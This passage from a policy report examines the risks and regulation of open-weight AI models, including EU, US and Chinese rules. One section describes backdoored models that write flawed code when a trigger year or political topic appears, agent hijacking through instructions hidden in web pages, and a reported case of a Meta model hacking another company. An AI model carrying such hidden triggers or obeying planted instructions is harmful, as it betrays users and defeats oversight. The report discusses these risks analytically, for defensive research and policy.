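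Seven months of early access is more useful, at least for those who get it. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has similar hacking ability, in October and published its weights in November. Organisations outside the group had less time to prepare with a model of that strength, and they include most of the small companies and public bodies that are slowest to update their systems.

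A long delay also hurts defenders, the people who protect computer systems. OpenAI complained that the US government's process for GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from them. When the government restricted another frontier model, 100 security experts objected for the same reason, The Next Web reports. Thinking Machines acknowledges the problem and says that stages have to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

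Delaying a model's full release by months may make little difference in biology. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, as a sign that defence against a new pathogen takes years even in the best case. A staged release would help against biological threats only if governments used the time to build lasting defences, such as faster vaccine production.

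Organisations with early access could publish the share of affected machines that were safe after two weeks, three months and six months. This could help developers judge how long to delay a release to guard against hacking. If most machines were still exposed after two weeks but few after three months, a developer would have good reason to wait three months.

### Whether open models help defence as much as attack

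Zuckerberg argues that wide access favours defenders. If only one person had superhuman hacking skills, he writes, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had them, people would use them to make every system more secure. He also expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers.

The best example in his favour is a recent breach at Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models. Safeguards prevented American models from helping Hugging Face investigate, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2. But open tools help attackers too. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

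Zuckerberg's thought experiment leaves out the time it takes to repair a system. Attackers and defenders with the same model may find a flaw equally quickly, but the defender then has to write a fix, test it and get it installed everywhere, while the attacker needs only one machine that was missed. The advantage in computing power also belongs mainly to governments and large companies, so it doesn't help a small hospital much. Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most code verifiably secure, which would leave attackers less to exploit, but open models with strong hacking skills are already available.

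So far, attackers don't seem to have made full use of these models. An expert quoted by Axios said that many of the AI-written attack programs researchers had found in real use by June were poor, and that attackers' skill lagged behind their ambitions. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have come out since then.

The case for open models is weaker in biology. Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so on a large scale. He says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. A company can do that with a hosted model, but not with weights that people have already downloaded. Zuckerberg also favors controlling the physical materials needed to make a weapon. Amodei worries that future models could help people make pandemic viruses from widely available materials, which would make such controls much less effective.

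Researchers could compare hacking in the months before and after the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. They would need to know how soon attackers exploited newly disclosed flaws, how soon organisations fixed them, and which models each side used. If attacks sped up more than repairs did, and investigators found that many of the attackers had used K3.1 Pro, that would be good evidence against releasing similar models.

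### Whether one country's restraint matters

Lambert argues that an American ban would achieve little if China did not adopt one too, because anyone who meant harm could still download a Chinese model. He thinks only a global agreement could limit what open models can do. Amodei largely agrees, saying that testing would have to be global to be effective and that China might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten it too.

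The release of gpt-oss illustrates how little one developer's caution can achieve. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become before releasing it, but that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

The effect of withholding weights depends on which country leads. If every American developer had kept its weights private in 2026, the best open-weight model in early December would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese developer had done so, the best would have been Amazon's Ergo, which was 84 days further behind the closed models on the Progress Index. That figure is for general ability, and the delay for hacking could be longer or shorter. If developers in the leading country withhold their weights, they can therefore delay open access to a given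 level of ability by a few months, which is worthwhile only if defenders use that time.

Officials in Beijing are considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced open models, The Next Web reports. If they impose those limits, the time a developer elsewhere takes to match the best Chinese release would show how much one country's restraint achieves.

### Whether concentrated control is the greater danger

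Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading AI companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that says it almost never agrees with him, supports him on this point. It fears a future in which "oligarchs control everything".

Amodei's greatest fear is also concentrated power, but in the hands of authoritarian governments. He considers open weights irrelevant to that danger, because such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. He would rather keep advanced chips away from those governments.

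Open weights weaken the commercial power of closed developers. Google's models received the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek's overtook them in August 2026. Open weights offer less protection against a company or state with a stronger private model and far more chips. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and most people can use the largest ones only through a hosting service.

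Zuckerberg's own essay supports part of this objection. He warns that a self-improving AI system might gain more power than everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing capacity. To prevent this, he proposes that several companies build enough capacity to compete and devote most of it to individual people's goals. Publishing weights would be only a small part of this plan.

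Evidence can't fully settle whether powerful models should be released, because people disagree about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a gradual loss of freedom. But evidence about how closely open models follow the best private ones could narrow the disagreement. Releasing open models limits what closed developers can do with their lead if that lead stays within a few months. This protection will be weak if the private models pull far ahead, while the risk of misuse will remain.

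### Objections to Chinese models

One objection to Chinese models in particular, regardless of their capabilities, is censorship. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, about as much as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

Supporters reply that anyone can retrain an open-weight model. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Retraining works well for obvious refusals, but a slanted answer that looks normal is harder to correct because someone has to notice the slant first.

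Hidden behaviour is a harder problem. In principle, a developer could train a model to write safe code except when a certain word or date appears in the request. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. This may be a side effect of training the model to follow official views, and CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done it on purpose.

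CAISI's July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 offer only limited reassurance. The model appeared more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. But resistance to outside attackers doesn't rule out behaviour that the developer planted.

Having a model's weights is only limited help in finding a hidden trigger, because nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code. Retraining may not remove a trigger that nobody has found. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to insert flaws into code when the prompt gave a certain year, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. Still, outsiders can test an open-weight model as often as they like on a computer with no internet connection, which they can't do with a closed one. The best precautions are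 to limit what the model can access and to check the code it writes, and they make sense for American models too. To find out how far to trust inspection, researchers could plant triggers in copies of a large model and count how many of them independent auditors find.

The third objection is dependence on Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are the most widely used. If Beijing stopped new releases, existing copies would keep working and Western hosts could still serve them. But users would miss later improvements, and anyone who switched to another model would have to repeat their fine-tuning and tests. In July, Lambert urged American companies to publish a comparable model. Inkling 2 Small and Ergo have since given Western users a reasonable alternative for many tasks, so this objection is weaker than it was in the summer.

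### How Meta's position changed

Meta has moved from openness to caution and back in little more than two years. In 2024, it published the largest version of Llama 3.1, and Zuckerberg championed open models. He had already said that Meta might stop releasing them if their capabilities changed significantly (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

A year later, Meta was more openly cautious. In *Personal Superintelligence*, from July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights private.

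In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing "some" open models and criticised companies that keep powerful ones to themselves. The essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Meta published Muse Spark Open in October.

Throughout these changes, Meta kept the right to withhold any model it considered too dangerous. Concern about danger is unlikely to fully explain the changes, because the model Meta released in 2026 was much more capable than the Llama models it had published before. Commercial interests probably mattered too. Lambert notes that large companies often support open models because cheap AI makes their other products more valuable.

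Zuckerberg has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. The criteria will presumably cover the three areas in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI. The directors' new power should make it harder for one person to reverse the policy again, though Zuckerberg still controls the company. He did not say in the essay whether the directors would publish their reviews.

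## What governments require and have proposed

No major jurisdiction bans developers from publishing the weights of a powerful model. The European Union imposes the most requirements on a release, US federal law imposes almost none, and China mainly regulates the services that companies offer to the Chinese public. Most of the new proposals in 2026 were American and aimed at Chinese models, but the federal government had adopted none of the main ones by early December.

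### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2025, a developer that puts a new one on the EU market has had to:

- keep technical documentation about training and testing, and show it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
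- publish a summary of the content used for training
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

Article 53(2), reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, removes the first two duties for a model with a free and open-source licence, as long as the weights and information about its architecture and use are public. On the same conditions, Article 54 removes the duty to appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, because a model's weights reveal little about the data used to train it.

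The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat uploading a model's weights as putting the model on the market. Under the guidelines, the developer that uploads the weights is responsible for them, rather than the website that stores them. A developer outside the EU can avoid this responsibility by clearly excluding the EU market. The duties then pass to whoever builds the model into a product and sells it there.

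The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can dispute that presumption, and the Commission can classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties cover open-source models.

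Few developers publish how much computation they used for training, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The table shows how much training text would bring each model to the threshold.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ operations | Licence | Open-source under the guidelines? |
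|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104B | 16 trillion | Custom | No |
| Ergo | 55B | 30 trillion | Custom | No |
| Hy4 | 50B | 33 trillion | Apache 2.0 (preview) | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | 42B | 40 trillion | Custom | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 40B | 42 trillion | Custom | Probably not |
| Inkling 2 Small | 17B | 98 trillion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16B | 104 trillion | MIT | Yes |

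Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. With that much text, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be at more than twice the threshold and Ergo and Hy4 slightly above it, while the last two models in the table would be at little more than a third of it. Reinforcement learning raises all of these totals. The guidelines count the computation used to generate private training data, including attempts the developer discards. They don't count the training of a teacher model used for distillation, so a small model can gain a good deal of ability from its teacher without getting closer to the threshold.

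The number of training operations depends on active parameters, so a very capable model can still fall below the threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which slightly outscored K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own hacking test, may be an example. If its training stayed under the threshold, the stricter duties would apply only if the Commission designated it.

### Whether the custom licences qualify

Under the guidelines, a licence is free and open-source only if anyone may obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Developers may require credit, so Moonshot's and Meta's branding requirements may be acceptable. Developers may also set restrictions that protect public safety, if these are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. Amazon's ban on using Ergo for fraud or hacking would probably be allowed.

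Kimi K3, Ergo and Muse Spark Open do not qualify because of the revenue clauses in their licences, even though most users will never reach the thresholds. The guidelines specifically rule out extra licensing above a certain number of users, separate commercial licences for particular uses, and payment for use above a certain scale. The revenue clauses are restrictions of this kind.

GLM-5.3 is a closer case, because Z.ai asks very large hosts for a security review rather than a commercial agreement. The company could call this a safety measure, but the Commission would probably reject that argument, because the condition depends on how rich the host is and Z.ai alone decides what the review covers. The EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act differently from the Commission's guidelines.

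A developer whose licence fails the test takes on fairly light duties. It has to write documentation, share some of it and appoint a representative. K3.1 Pro seems very likely to be over the computation threshold, in which case Moonshot would have those duties even under an MIT licence. The licence matters more for models like Inkling 2 Small, whose developer may avoid some paperwork because it chose Apache 2.0.

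### When the EU rules became enforceable

Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring the rules on models, which had then been in force for a year. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, impose fines and require a developer to withdraw a model from the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

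Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Alibaba published an updated Qwen3-235B in late July 2025 and gets the extra time, but OpenAI published gpt-oss, a similar release, on 5 August and does not. A separate set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

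Enforcement will probably be slow at first, because the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Developers can make the process easier by signing a voluntary code of practice, because the Commission then mostly checks whether they follow the code. Those that don't sign must show that they comply in another way, and can expect more requests for information. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, more than a year before it released Muse Spark Open.

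### US federal policy

The Commerce Department published the first full federal review of open weights in July 2024. The department found too little evidence of added risk to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the most capable models and prepare to act if the evidence changed. President Biden had ordered the review in his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. In January 2025, the department issued a rule that would have put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the department abandoned it that May.

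The Trump administration then went from tolerating open models to encouraging them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the decision to release weights to developers. The administration argued in the plan that open models help startups and researchers and could become global standards, so the country needed good American ones. The plan, which Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes as a policy roadmap, created no legal duties for developers that published weights.

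On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which was his administration's first real step towards testing AI models before release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft days earlier. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026), by lawyers at Lewis Brisbois, calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted almost anything that might slow AI.

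Under the order, intelligence and security agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using this part as the legal basis for a compulsory licence or approval before release. A mandatory test would therefore need some other authority, most likely a new law.

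The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework that followed reportedly does. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) describes it as an exemption for American companies' models. The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders know its contents only from such reports.

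The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall published weights if a model turns out to be dangerous. It made more sense in August, when the best American open-weight models were well behind both closed models and Chinese ones. Inkling 2 Small and Ergo have since narrowed that gap. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jumped, so the government may have left itself room to respond.

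### State laws

California and New York have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

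Neither law exempts open weights, but their threshold for training computation is ten times the EU's. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, and Ergo about 300 trillion. For K3.1 Pro to reach it through reinforcement learning instead, that stage would have to use several times as much computation as the rest of its training. The laws therefore probably apply to few, if any, current open-weight models, though they could cover Meta or Amazon because of a larger closed model.

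In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut down only the copies under their own control. The governor vetoed it. A bipartisan draft released around the time of Trump's June order would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026).

### Measures against Chinese models

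Some US officials have wanted to keep Chinese open-weight models out of the country since at least 2025. That summer the Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its power to protect domestic supply chains, but other officials blocked them because they feared the rules would harm innovation. Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays both accounts from Axios. One of Axios's sources expected procurement rules, blacklisting threats and public pressure on companies that use the models, an approach "slower and more durable" than a ban.

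That was a good forecast, although most of these measures are still only proposals.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain rules (2025) | US companies | Blocked inside the administration |
| Ban after Kimi K3 | US users and hosts | Discussed, not adopted |
| Blacklisting over distillation | Firms that export to the Chinese developers | Threatened, not adopted |
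| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Defense Department | The final defence act was not yet law |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Introduced on 1 October |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | US companies | Under discussion |

The blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods or technology to anyone on it. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions if investigators found that Chinese companies had stolen intellectual property through distillation. Zhou found that Washington had listed no company on those grounds by mid-October.

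Adding a developer to the Entity List wouldn't stop Americans from using its models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and 29 companies hosted its GLM-5.3 model in November 2026. The list restricts what a Chinese company can buy from the United States, such as chips, and has little effect on files the company gives away. Financial sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with a developer, which would block deals such as the revenue shares Moonshot wants from American cloud companies.

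The procurement bills are more precise. Section 1651 would require the Defense Department to ban models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and four other Chinese developers. The ban would also cover "derivative models", including fine-tuned, compressed, merged and distilled versions. The China FIREWALL Act would apply a similar ban across the federal government and extend it to software that relies on a banned model, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. An American company that built its product on Alibaba's Qwen could therefore lose its federal customers.

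On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the defence act that Senate and House negotiators had agreed on. Suppliers to the Pentagon should check that version rather than the Senate's original section 1651, because negotiators often change or drop provisions. Some narrower limits already exist. For example, Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025.

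The newest idea is to make companies say on their websites if they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from 20 November. Airbnb would have to disclose because its customer service agent uses Qwen. The company replied that most of its AI is American and that it runs the Chinese models only through US-based providers. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

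The Republican chairs of two House committees are investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI and have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, which built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi. The investigation may discourage some companies from using Chinese models even if it leads to no new rule. A firm that sells or hopes to sell to the government has good reason to choose Inkling 2 Small over a slightly better Chinese model.

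### China's rules and official support

China's main rules apply to AI services rather than to model files. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures don't cover research and development that isn't offered to the mainland public, so posting weights on Hugging Face for foreign users seems to fall outside them.

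The leading Chinese developers still have to comply, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all run chatbots in China. This probably explains some of the censorship in their open-weight models, since training a separate version for users elsewhere would cost extra. The rules focus on content and don't require developers to show that a model is safe from misuse in hacking or biology before publishing its weights.

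Beijing officially supports open release. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. Zhang quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian as saying in March 2026 that China encourages open source to make AI more accessible and wants the technology to become an international public good.

Chinese officials are now considering limits on foreign access that would reverse that policy for the most advanced models. They could use China's list of restricted technology exports, which already includes some kinds of AI, such as the personalised recommendation algorithms that complicated the sale of TikTok. No such restriction stopped Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Alibaba kept its largest Qwen4 model closed, but it had commercial reasons to do so.

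### What a rule can reach once copies have spread

A government can prevent misuse of a model's weights most reliably before anyone has downloaded them. The European Commission can now order a developer to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model. A withdrawal order could end access to a closed model within hours, but for the open-weight K3.1 Pro it would stop only new downloads from Moonshot and the company's own service to European customers. Fines are also harder to collect from a company with no offices or assets in Europe.

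If the US required models to pass a test before release, developers could also challenge the requirement under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas, and developers could argue that it protects weights too. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can read a model's weights to learn what the model does, and no court is known to have settled whether the amendment protects them.

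After a model is released, the companies that host it are the easiest to regulate. They are registered businesses with public price lists, and most people can use the largest models only through them. No US rule makes American hosts legally liable for the Chinese models they serve. If one did, most hosts would probably drop K3.1 Pro, and most of its ordinary American users would lose access. The rule would not stop people from running Qwen4-35B-A3B themselves, because it runs on a Mac mini. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that downloads could make an outright ban almost impossible to enforce.

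Even for the largest models, a rule on hosts would stop law-abiding companies such as banks and airlines but not criminal groups, which could use a host in another country or rent ordinary servers with graphics cards and load the weights themselves. Restrictions on hosting are therefore better suited to reducing American companies' dependence on Chinese models than to preventing cyberattacks.

Governments can control public buyers even more easily, at least in theory, because they write the contracts. But they have to know what they are buying. In September, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. If an agency can overlook a model from a well-known Chinese company, it will have much more trouble spotting derivative models. An auditor with both sets of weights can usually tell that one model is a fine-tuned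 copy of another, because fine-tuning changes most of the weights only slightly. Distillation leaves no such trace, because a model trained on another's outputs can start from entirely different weights. Many suppliers also offer their models only through an API and won't let anyone inspect the weights.

The derivative clause could apply to a lot of American software, because most of the large open-weight models that American developers released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. A strict reading would exclude all of these adapted models from defence work, while a loose one would let suppliers sell a Chinese model under a new name. A disclosure rule with penalties for false statements would help, because suppliers usually know which model they built on even when an auditor can't tell.

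People who alter a model after downloading it are mostly beyond these rules. Under the EU guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The guidelines also mention significant changes in systemic risk, so the Commission might still try to hold people who remove refusals responsible, but many of them publish under pseudonyms. Hugging Face and similar sites could remove the altered copies they find, which would make it harder for casual users to get them.

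Governments have to rely on ordinary criminal law against the most determined users. Trump's June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such prosecutions don't depend on which model was used or on control over its weights, but prosecutors can act only after an attack and only if they can identify the attacker.
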